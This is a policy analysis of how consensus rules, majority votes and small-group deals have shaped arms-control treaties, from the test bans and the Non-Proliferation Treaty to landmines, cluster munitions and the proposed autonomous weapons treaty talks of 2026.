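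The workaround took three weeks from India's refusal, but its supporters were uneasy. Ebo and Prizeman note that Australia itself said the "particular and exceptional circumstances" should not set a precedent, that Russia insisted on the same point, and that many states agreed while praising the Conference's usual procedures. The supporters saved one treaty while promising to leave the consensus rule alone.

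India has still not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, ratify it. India's objection did not stop the text from being adopted, but it still helps keep the treaty from binding anyone. Even so, states have mostly observed the ban. North Korea is the only state known to have tested since 1998, when India and Pakistan held their last tests.

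### Three objections to the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of conventional weapons, which every state has, and does not limit how many a state may own. Iran, North Korea and Syria were therefore not behind in a technology that the treaty would have frozen. All three were minor arms exporters in 2013, and UN embargoes already banned much of what Iran and North Korea sold. Syria's government was fighting a civil war with mostly Russian weapons.

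Syria, Iran and North Korea gave reasons that went beyond the general complaint about exporters and importers. Syria objected that the text did not ban supplying arms to rebels, Iran wanted a ban on arming aggressors, and North Korea said that the big exporters could use the treaty for political ends. The three governments were probably protecting their arms trade and supplies rather than keeping room to catch up. The treaty forbids exports that would break a UN embargo or that the exporter knows will be used in crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians, and all three had good reason to expect that other states would invoke those clauses against their suppliers or their own sales.

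The conference met under a consensus rule because many states, including the United States, had insisted on one from the start. A first conference ended without a treaty in July 2012 when the United States, the largest arms exporter, asked for more time and Russia and others joined in. That request delayed the treaty by eight months, while the three states that objected in March 2013 delayed it by five days.

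Those five days began with an argument about what consensus means. Supporters of Mexico's proposal to adopt the text anyway could say that the UN had no single agreed definition, and that a rule meant to encourage compromise should not let three governments defeat nearly all the others. But consensus usually means that no one formally objects, and all three had formally objected. If three objections were not enough to block consensus, the conference would have had to decide whether five or ten would be, and whether it mattered who objected, with no principled way to draw the line. Russia, which often uses the rule itself, had an obvious interest in resisting the proposal, but the president's ruling that there was no consensus also followed the natural reading of the rules.

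The block did little to hold back the treaty's supporters, because the General Assembly was due to hear a report on the conference as soon as it ended and could then vote. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April by an official count of 154 to 3. Ebo and Prizeman record that Angola, which had abstained, and Cape Verde, which had not voted, said afterwards that they had meant to vote yes, which would have made the count 156 to 3 with 22 abstentions. Russia, China and India were among the states that abstained.

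The supporters got their treaty quickly, and it entered into force in December 2014. At their first meeting, in Cancún in August 2015, its parties agreed by consensus on rules that let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance if consensus fails. None of the three objectors has joined, and the treaty had little effect on their governments. Russia has not joined either, so the treaty never restricted the supplier that mattered most to Syria.

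### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences

The 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years. Each conference tries to agree on a political document about how well states are keeping their promises. The treaty stays in force even if the conference fails to agree, so an objector can block much less here than in the other cases.

The conferences can vote on a text after a 48-hour delay if the president decides that delegates have exhausted every effort at consensus. Adopting it takes two-thirds of those present and voting, who must also make up a majority of the participating states. If all of the roughly 130 states at the 2026 conference had voted, 87 votes would have been enough. No conference has adopted a decision this way. Ebo and Prizeman explain that most states think a document without consensus would be politically weak, and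 that the nuclear powers could ignore one they had rejected.

In 2015, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to reach agreement at their review conference because of a dispute over a planned conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The United States complained that other states would not accept a conference based on "the principles of consensus and equality". It wanted a consensus rule so that Israel, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty, could block decisions it opposed. In 2022, Russia prevented agreement because it objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

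The third failure came in May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that a paragraph in the final draft said Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them anonymously that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran conflict as the primary cause of the failure.

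Iran has no nuclear weapons, so it counts as a weak state in this technology. But as a party to the treaty it has already promised not to acquire them, and the paragraph would have added no new legal duty. The dispute was over public blame, in a year when the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. Either side could have ended the dispute by giving way.

Unusually, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward, so no state had to object formally. He told reporters that "No one [state] blocked consensus", because he had seen that there was none. This kept him neutral and spared everyone a public confrontation, but it let each side blame the other. The American delegate said that Iran had held the treaty's members "hostage", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

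On the last day the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, Russia rejected it, and China said that states could not pick out one part of a package. Chatham House attributes the request to the president and lists Iran among the objectors too. The paragraphs did not concern Iran's nuclear programme, so by then the objectors were blocking a reform of the meetings over an unrelated dispute.

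The regional disputes may not be the whole explanation. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that single regional issues deadlocked all three conferences, and argues that review conferences should not focus on them. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. The 2026 drafts support this reading. They shrank from 13 pages to 8, and the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their other quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. References to no first use, a halt in making bomb material and keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons all disappeared. Two further paragraphs, on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, were removed in the last round, apparently because Russia objected.

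By the final day, the draft required so little of the nuclear powers that they lost almost nothing when it failed. Dropping the regional issues would have removed the visible obstacle, but probably not the reason so few states were willing to make concessions to reach agreement. The last agreed document dates from 2010, and the next conference is due in 2031.

### The United States and the biological weapons ban

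The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. In the 1990s its parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add one, and by 2001 they had a nearly complete draft. That July the United States rejected the draft and said it would not support further work on it. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year.

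The United States was a leader in this field, not a laggard, with the world's largest biotechnology industry and the largest programme for defence against biological weapons. It argued that inspectors would miss real cheaters, because a small laboratory can make a weapon and then clean up, and would expose the secrets of companies and defence researchers. The first objection is strong, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. The second was also self-interested, because the country with the most laboratories would have the most to show inspectors. That September, newspapers reported that the United States had been running secret defensive projects, one of which built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet.

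The other parties did not continue without it. They held meetings on less contentious subjects until 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention, whose topics included verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said this had broken a 21-year deadlock.

The working group also decides by consensus and has almost run out of time. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes how the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, marked paragraphs green once delegates had agreed them formally and yellow if they had agreed them only in informal talks. By the end of the August session, green and yellow paragraphs covered 93.5% of the text, but agreement is further away than that figure suggests. Delegations reopened several yellow paragraphs on the opening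 day, beginning with the first, and even the green ones lapse if the parties do not accept the whole report. Meyer had set aside the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions and whether the new bodies should work by consensus.

Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and a week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention, which would make it easier for each to avoid being isolated. The United States also held out on several points. It raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the verification section, opposed letting donors outside the convention, such as the EU, pay into a fund, and was the only state to refuse wording on the geographical representation of experts. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on one proposal.

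The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Even if adopted, the draft would create only a body for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a group to continue discussing verification, with no inspection system. Bencini warned that without agreement the process could collapse and return to where it stood in 2021. Some delegates have begun to talk privately about moving to another forum. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

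### Why some objections only caused delay

Four of these disputes concerned a new treaty or protocol, and the length of the delay varied enormously:

| Agreement | Objector | Time from objection to adoption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | Iran, North Korea and Syria, 2013 | 5 days | In force since 2014 |
| Nuclear test ban | India, 1996 | 3 weeks | Adopted, not in force |
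| Ban on making bomb material | Pakistan, 2009 | Not adopted after 17 years | Negotiations never started |
| Biological weapons inspections | United States, 2001 | Not adopted after 25 years | Discussed in a working group |

The timing of the objections partly explains this. India and the three opponents of the Arms Trade Treaty objected to finished texts, which supporters could take to the General Assembly within days or weeks. Pakistan stopped the negotiations before they could produce a text. Gathering a majority is much harder without a text, because governments cannot tell what they would be voting for. Objecting early also looks less drastic, as Pakistan's argument over timetables and chairs did.

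A text alone was not enough, though, since the 2001 protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention was almost finished and still failed. The outcome there depended on how much the agreement was worth without the objector. An exporter that joins the Arms Trade Treaty restricts its own sales, which does some good whether or not Syria joins. Laboratory inspections that left out the United States would have missed the largest biotechnology industry, and other governments would have had to explain to their own companies why they had to accept inspections when American companies did not.

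Pakistan's importance is more indirect. Its output of bomb material is small by Cold War standards, but India would be unlikely to stop producing while Pakistan went on, and China watches India. Pakistan's refusal alone could therefore undo the treaty for the countries where it would matter most. This fits Underdal's point that only indispensable states have a real veto, if one counts the states that would follow the objector out. India was indispensable to the test ban in a narrower sense, because the drafters had listed it among the states that had to ratify, though the ban on testing has mostly held anyway.

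The supporters also need to be willing to leave the forum. All five recognised nuclear powers backed the test ban, and they accepted Australia's move to take it to the General Assembly in New York. China, Russia and India have all wanted any negotiation on bomb material to stay in the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan can stop it. In the 2010s the General Assembly voted to set up two groups of experts on the subject, and Pakistan stayed out. Their reports set out options for a treaty, but neither group had a mandate to negotiate one. The UN's rules allowed the Assembly to go further, but it did not because enough governments preferred no treaty to one made without the states that mattered.

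The outcomes did not correlate with how advanced the objector was. Pakistan's economy is tiny next to that of the United States, yet both countries stopped their talks completely. Four cases are too few to rely on heavily, especially since talks that one state quietly discouraged before they began leave hardly any record, and a government may object only where it expects to succeed.

Delaying an agreement can also be enough to give the objector what it wants. Less than two years after the 1996 vote, India carried out the nuclear tests that the ban would have forbidden. Pakistan had fewer than 100 warheads when the programme of work lapsed in 2009, and it has about 170 now. Negotiations begun that year might have taken a decade, and Pakistan could have built some of the added warheads from material it already had. But even if Pakistan dropped its objection now, the treaty would start from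 the larger stockpile.

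## Does letting states vote solve the problem?

A vote lets a majority adopt a text over an objection, but it can't make the objector join. Since 1997, supporters of bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons have given up on consensus forums and negotiated treaties under rules that allowed voting. They finished each treaty in seven to 15 months, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out of all three.

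### Ways to reach a vote

The most direct way to stop a state from blocking an agreement is a voting fallback, which lets a set majority decide if consensus fails. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences and the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty both have one. But a forum that decides by consensus can only add a fallback by consensus, so in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Russia and the United States would have to agree to give up their vetoes.

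Even with a two-thirds rule, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons might not win every vote in the CCW. By September 2026, 70 of its 128 parties were willing to negotiate on the expert group's text. Abstentions don't usually count under such rules, so 70 votes in favour would pass a motion only if no more than 35 parties voted against.

States that can fall back on a vote rarely do so. Members of the nuclear ban treaty disagreed over whether their rules of procedure should let a single state block a decision. Ebo and Prizeman report that the members settled on a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but took every decision at their first three meetings by consensus.

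Ebo and Prizeman also suggest a more modest reform, in which states keep consensus for substance but vote on procedure. That would have quickly settled the argument in November 2026 over when observers could speak. It might not have saved the word "negotiate", because Russia could have argued that a treaty mandate is substantive.

Supporters can also ask the UN General Assembly to call a conference. This does not guarantee a vote, because the Assembly can require the conference to decide by consensus, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty. The resolution behind the nuclear ban did not mention decision rules, so the Assembly's own rules applied by default. The conference then adopted rules that allowed a two-thirds vote.

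The Assembly can also vote on a text that states negotiated elsewhere, as it did with the test ban in 1996. It adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty that way in 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions. The United States and the Soviet Union had written most of that treaty and wanted it adopted, so the vote helped the two strongest powers.

The remaining option is a separate conference. One government invites the others, proposes the rules of procedure in advance and may admit only states that have already endorsed the goal. Supporters of both the landmine and cluster munitions bans did this.

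### Landmines

The CCW's first review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 and ended in Geneva in May 1996. (Ebo and Prizeman date it to 1980, the year states adopted the convention.) Many governments wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines, but the conference produced only an amended protocol. It requires mines to be detectable and restricts those that do not disable themselves to fenced, marked and monitored areas.

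That October, 75 states that supported a ban met in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes the rules for the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997. To take full part, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a ban that year. Other states could only observe. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could change the text.

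The delegates never used that rule, but it probably affected the result. At Oslo, the United States asked for looser definitions, provisions to delay the treaty's entry into force, and a geographic exception that would have covered the Korean peninsula. Under consensus, it could have held up the text until the others agreed. Instead, the other states rejected the proposals, and the United States did not sign.

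In December 1997, more than 120 states signed a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and gives members four years to destroy their stocks. By 2022 the treaty had 164 parties, which had destroyed over 55 million mines. The 33 states outside it included China, Russia and the United States.

Five members have since left. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus, and Finland made the same decision weeks later. All five gave formal notice that summer. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow a state at war to leave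 until the fighting ends.

Five states are only about 3% of the membership, but they include every NATO member with a land border with Russia except Norway. They had come to see the ban as giving up a weapon that the neighbour they feared most had kept. A vote could not have solved that problem in 1997, because Russia would not have joined a total ban on any terms.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs don't explode until someone picks them up. At the CCW review conference in November 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon, several states blocked a proposal to negotiate a protocol on them. Norway announced on the last day that it would start its own process.

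In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington followed. As with landmines, only states that endorsed a declaration could take full part in the final round. Norway and a small group of allies wrote the drafts themselves and revised them after each meeting, so the text never filled with square brackets as the Geneva mandate did in November 2026.

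In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation, without needing the two-thirds vote that the conference's president could have called. The text still contains compromises with military powers. It allows members to fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, and it exempts weapons with fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb can detect and strike a single target and disables itself when it fails. States therefore treated bombs that find their own targets as safer, which makes it harder to cite the convention as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons.

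Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the 110 parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. It knew of no member that had used the weapon since 2008. Among states outside the convention, Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, the first member to do so.

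### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear ban came through the General Assembly. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, and 127 states then signed a pledge to seek a ban. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2015 review conference failed, 138 states voted to set up a working group on disarmament law. In 2016, 123 states in the Assembly's arms committee voted for a negotiating conference.

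On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against because the treaty conflicted with its NATO obligations, lacked adequate verification and, in its view, undermined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection would have stopped the treaty.

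The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. None of them had any, so, as France predicted in 2017, it has not led to the dismantling of a single warhead. Its supporters answer that it was meant to make the weapons less acceptable over time and to press the nuclear powers to keep their promise to disarm. So far those powers have been modernising their arsenals.

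Support also shrank as the commitment became more serious. The working group received 138 votes, negotiations received 123 and the text received 122. By October 2022, 68 states had become parties, about half the number that had voted for the working group.

The three treaties reached very different numbers of military allies of the United States:

| Treaty | Launch to adoption | How states adopted it | Today's 32 NATO members that joined | Still members in March 2026 |
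|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | 11 months | No vote needed | 31 | 26 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 15 months | Acclamation | 24 | 23 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | 7 months | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | 0 | 0 |

All three processes allowed a two-thirds vote, so the voting rule cannot explain why NATO support ranged from nearly complete to none. The weapon's importance to the alliance explains it much better. Most European armies could manage without landmines in 1997, but NATO's defence plans depend on nuclear weapons.

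The effect of the voting rule is also hard to separate from the effect of who took part. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, credits the speed of these processes to four features: a common purpose, voting, deadlines and wide participation. The conferences on landmines and cluster munitions asked states to commit to a ban before giving them a full role, and the nuclear powers boycotted the third conference. States that already supported a ban might have agreed quickly under any decision rule. The Dutch vote is the only clear case among the three of a treaty that would have failed without voting.

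### What statistics and experiments can show

Case studies of successful treaties leave out talks that never produced one, so it helps to look at larger samples. Sommerer and colleagues (2022) studied 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011. They measured performance by how fast each organisation's output of decisions grew from year to year, and compared it with three design features: "pooling", or the degree to which governments give up their vetoes and let majorities decide; the authority governments had delegated to independent bodies, such as a secretariat; and the access they gave to outside groups, such as campaigners and companies.

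Organisations with more pooling performed better, even after accounting for the other two features. Access for outside groups also helped, but mainly in organisations with more majority voting. The landmine and cluster munitions processes fit that combination, since they allowed voting and gave campaigners nearly the same standing as governments. In a consensus forum, one government can block an agreement even if campaigners have persuaded a hundred others.

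This evidence is of limited use for arms treaties, for two reasons. First, output is measured by counting decisions, so an organisation that passes many minor resolutions scores well whether or not anyone obeys them. Second, governments do not choose voting rules at random. Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* that the rules depend on the range of an organisation's policies and the size of its membership. If states keep their vetoes where they disagree most, consensus bodies would produce fewer decisions even if the consensus rule itself had no effect.

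Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter assigns the rule. A common design is a bargaining game. Suppose five people have 100 to divide. One of them, picked at random, proposes a split and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks by 10% and the computer picks a new proposer. On average, a player can then expect a fifth of 90, or 18, from the next round, so a player who cares only about average winnings should accept any offer of at least 18 now:

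| Rule | Proposer keeps | Others receiving 18 | Others receiving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 64 | 2 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 28 | 4 | 0 |

In theory, both proposals pass immediately, but *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) found that people rejected offers more often under unanimity than under majority rule. Groups also lost more money to delay under unanimity, both because of these rejections and because everyone had to agree. A likely reason for the rejections is that holding out is safer under unanimity. In the example, a player who rejects an offer under majority rule has a 40% chance of getting nothing in the next round, whereas under unanimity the next proposer has to offer everyone something.

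A follow-up on group size, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), found that proposals failed more often in larger groups and that unanimity was slower than majority rule in groups of both sizes. Miller and Vanberg had expected the gap between the two rules to be wider in larger groups, but it was not. The gap should widen with size if each member independently has a small chance of blocking, so the result is a mild warning against relying on that calculation. But the laboratory groups were far smaller than the CCW, which has 128 parties.

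Players in these games are bound by the result, whereas states outvoted on a treaty can stay out of it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a veto encourages people to hold out, but they do little to show that outvoting holdouts would bring the same gains in arms control.

The theory behind these experiments also helps explain why governments like consensus. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that requiring more people to agree makes a decision harder to reach, but lowers the risk that others will impose something harmful on you. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (2025), Hoffer and Niederjohn let groups choose their own voting rule. Groups tended to pick looser rules when reaching a decision was expensive and the possible harm was small, and looser rules also led to higher group profits.

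A bad decision on security could do enormous harm to most states, so they have good reason to require consensus for decisions that bind everyone. They have much less reason to demand a veto over the adoption of a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. The harm to an outvoted state is political, since it may face criticism and pressure to join.

Governments have nevertheless been moving towards consensus. Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in its use, which she interprets as a move towards greater opacity. A recorded vote, by contrast, makes each state's position public. In October 2026 the Assembly's arms committee voted 163 to 5 on autonomous weapons, with 9 abstentions. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), the five were Belarus,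 Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

### The case for consensus

Consensus has credibility with governments, and it also saves work later. Diplomats reuse wording that everyone has accepted, without renegotiating it, but Ebo and Prizeman note that governments are less likely to do this with language adopted by vote. Supporters of a treaty passed over objections may therefore have to defend its basic terms at every later meeting.

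Human Rights Watch answers the point about credibility by counting members. In 2022 the CCW had 126 parties and its protocols had between 96 and 119 each, while the landmine ban had 164 and the cluster munitions ban had 110. These counts show that many governments accept treaties negotiated outside the UN, but not that those treaties cover the weapons that matter, since a count gives Tonga the same weight as China.

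The landmine case is the best evidence that consensus also keeps the major military powers in the talks. The amended CCW protocol of 1996 is far weaker than the landmine ban, but China, India, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States joined the protocol and not the ban. A modest rule that covers the largest stockpiles could in principle protect more civilians than a strict one that does not.

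The protocol has not stopped Russia from laying mines across large parts of Ukraine, much of it farmland. Other arms agreements that included Russia have broken down too. The treaty limiting tanks and artillery in Europe, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated by consensus, collapsed in 2023 when Russia withdrew and the NATO countries suspended it. So the landmine withdrawals of 2025 do not by themselves show that treaties adopted without the great powers are unusually fragile.

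Supporters of the bans also argue that the bans influence states that never join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political environment. American restraint on landmines is weaker evidence, because the United States stopped exporting them in 1992, before the ban existed, and resumed in 2024 to supply Ukraine. Stigma seems to affect companies and governments in peacetime, when they have little to lose by giving up a weapon, and to fade when a war makes the weapon useful.

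Another defence of consensus is that it protects small states from being outvoted. Human Rights Watch argues the opposite, that great powers block without hesitation while weaker governments hold back for fear of alienating their allies. Both views have some support. Human Rights Watch reported that at the CCW's 2021 review conference, Cuba joined Russia in blocking informal talks on incendiary weapons, although 20 states had called for discussions. So a small state did block the talks, but it did not have to face the other states alone.

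The strongest objection to voting is that some rules need the consent of the states that have to carry them out. Ebo and Prizeman distinguish limits on possessing nuclear weapons, which need the consent of the states that have them, from humanitarian rules, which states could plausibly adopt by more flexible procedures. Rules about conduct in war can begin with fewer states, because an army that stops using a weapon spares civilians even if other armies continue.

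Human Rights Watch answers that the absence of the nuclear powers made strong provisions possible, and that 124 states took part without them. It also points out that the talks that banned cluster munitions included more than half of the states that stockpiled them and two-thirds of those that had made or used them. The second reply is much better. Members can make a treaty as strong as they like if it restricts nothing they own, so its strength is weak evidence of its effect.

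Limits on autonomous weapons fall somewhere between rules of conduct and limits on possession. A duty to keep a human in charge of each attack is a rule of conduct that an army could adopt alone. But software can switch a drone from human control to autonomy, and other states would find it hard to check which setting an army had used. A government that expects its enemy to cheat or stay out may see this duty much as Poland now sees the landmine ban. A prohibition on systems designed to attack people, which Human Rights Watch also wants, would come closer to a limit on possession.

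### The choice after November 2026

Before the November conference, most supporters of a treaty still hoped to reach one through the CCW. The ICRC (2026) asked states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a protocol. In August the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General called it the "clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Belgium warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention. The mandate that followed runs to the end of 2028 and leaves the legal form open.

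Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will now have to pursue rules elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more cautious. He told Deen that whether anyone starts a process like Norway's depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028 and, if it produces nothing, on whether the majority is willing to act.

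Waiting for the talks to fail before starting a separate process could delay a treaty by about two years. If the talks fail at the end of 2028 and the separate process takes 15 months, as the one on cluster munitions did, a treaty would be ready in about spring 2030. Starting in early 2027 could produce one by spring 2028. Armies are already buying these weapons, and a government finds it harder to give up a system it has paid for and trained its soldiers to use.

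A core group already exists. The seven states that led the campaign for a negotiating mandate had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to the core groups behind all three earlier bans, and every member of the seven except Panama belonged to at least one, so they know how to run such a process. Norway, which led the process to ban cluster munitions, also called in October for a strong negotiating mandate.

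Some supporters worry that leaving would look like bad faith after years of asking the CCW to act. Human Rights Watch notes that a separate process need not stop work in Geneva, and that the parties' 2019 principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others. A parallel process could put pressure on the objectors, who would lose their influence over its text if they stayed away. But they might respond by doing even less in Geneva, and diplomats from small missions would have to cover both processes.

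The supporters would also have to choose between the General Assembly and a conference of their own. The Assembly offers UN legitimacy and includes states outside the CCW. 163 governments have just voted there in favour of moving to negotiations, but they urged the CCW to act and did not call for a new conference. If support fell as steeply as it did for the nuclear ban, which went from 138 votes to 68 parties in seven years, about 80 states would join the treaty. A conference of their own would let the seven limit full participation to committed states and write the first draft, but it would have less UN authority.

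A treaty adopted by vote would probably leave out the United States, Russia and Israel, at least at first. It is less clear whether the European members of NATO would join. If most of them did, the treaty would cover several large arms producers and would look more like the landmine ban in its early years. If they stayed out, it would look more like the nuclear ban, with few members that make the weapons. In November, diplomats listed Britain, France and Germany among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement, and the countries nearest Russia had just finished leaving the landmine ban.

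## Can a small group of states agree first and bring in the rest later?

The bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons began with states that mostly had little to give up, and the main military powers stayed away. A small-group agreement can also start with the states that have the technology. They settle a text among themselves, open it to everyone else and then put those that stay out at a disadvantage. Far fewer states can block such a deal. If each state has an independent 1% chance of objecting, a text has a 97% chance of passing among three states, compared with 28% in the CCW.

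A lagging state outside the group can refuse to join, but it cannot stop the founders from adopting the text. However, founders tend to write terms that suit themselves, which gives everyone else a reason to stay out.

### Three powers and a partial test ban

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, began talks in Geneva on ending nuclear tests. Fallout from open-air tests had alarmed the public. The talks later moved to a larger forum of five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight non-aligned ones, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an account from an association of American diplomats. Both sets of talks stalled over inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans and the British wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader,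 Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would allow no inspections, and withdrew an earlier offer of two or three. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the envoys saw no use in arguing. They replied that their governments preferred a complete ban on nuclear tests but would accept, without inspections, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments initialled the treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October, according to EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed*.

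The small size of the group explains only part of this success. The same three powers had negotiated alone from 1958 to early 1962 and failed. In Moscow, they narrowed the ban to exclude underground tests, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The exclusion was a serious limitation, because most of the world's nuclear tests took place after 1963, underground.

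About a hundred other states signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within months, but nearly all of them had no bomb and gave up nothing. France and China, the two that mattered most, refused. U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) lists both as nuclear powers outside the treaty, although China did not test a bomb until 1964. Both were behind the three founders and still relied on atmospheric tests, which are easier to carry out than underground ones. China denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the founders' monopoly. Either state would have had good reason to block the ban in a forum that needed its consent. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it at the International Court of Justice. China continued until 1980.

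The founders also kept a veto, because any amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all three original ones. In 1991 a conference of the parties considered turning the treaty into a complete ban. The United States and Britain opposed this, and the conference could only vote to continue consultations, by 74 to 2.

### Two powers write the Non-Proliferation Treaty

For their next treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union used a larger forum but kept control of the text. They had agreed between themselves to set up the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in 1961, according to a State Department history, and they chaired it together. Their diplomats worked out the treaty's main articles in private. The breakthrough came in the year before August 1967, according to a history by the American arms control agency, ACDA (2025). That month the two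 governments gave the committee identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

The other members could comment, and some of their comments changed the treaty. Egypt made a statement on the drafts in September 1967, and the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament was still discussing it seven meetings later. The first drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and put no time limit on the treaty. The final treaty obliges its parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, and it gave them the right to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* notes that the nuclear powers accepted this general language on disarmament as a long-range goal to make the deal easier.

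The committee worked by consensus, and some members still had objections. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, said that the committee could not endorse the treaty without unanimity, but he saw no problem in finding a procedural way to report the text and the state of the debate to the UN General Assembly. The superpowers took this route in 1968 and avoided a veto in the committee, which they had created themselves.

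The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, printed the Assembly's roll call along with the treaty. Argentina, Brazil, France and India, which all had nuclear programmes, abstained. Israel and Pakistan are not listed as opposing, abstaining or absent, so both must have voted for the treaty, though neither has ever joined it.

Outsiders objected mainly that the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them. When President Lyndon Johnson announced the draft, he replied in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967) that the issue was whether states would stop a bad situation from getting worse, not who had the weapons. This is a reasonable argument for a freeze, but any leader can make it about any technology, and India never accepted it.

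Staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carried a heavy penalty only later. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992, its members would sell nuclear fuel and reactors to states other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if those states opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. India went without most foreign nuclear supplies until it won an exemption in 2008, but it built its arsenal anyway. France and China both joined the treaty in 1992. The method worked on nearly everyone except a few states that considered the bomb essential to their security, which were the states the treaty most needed.

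### A small group that one member can block

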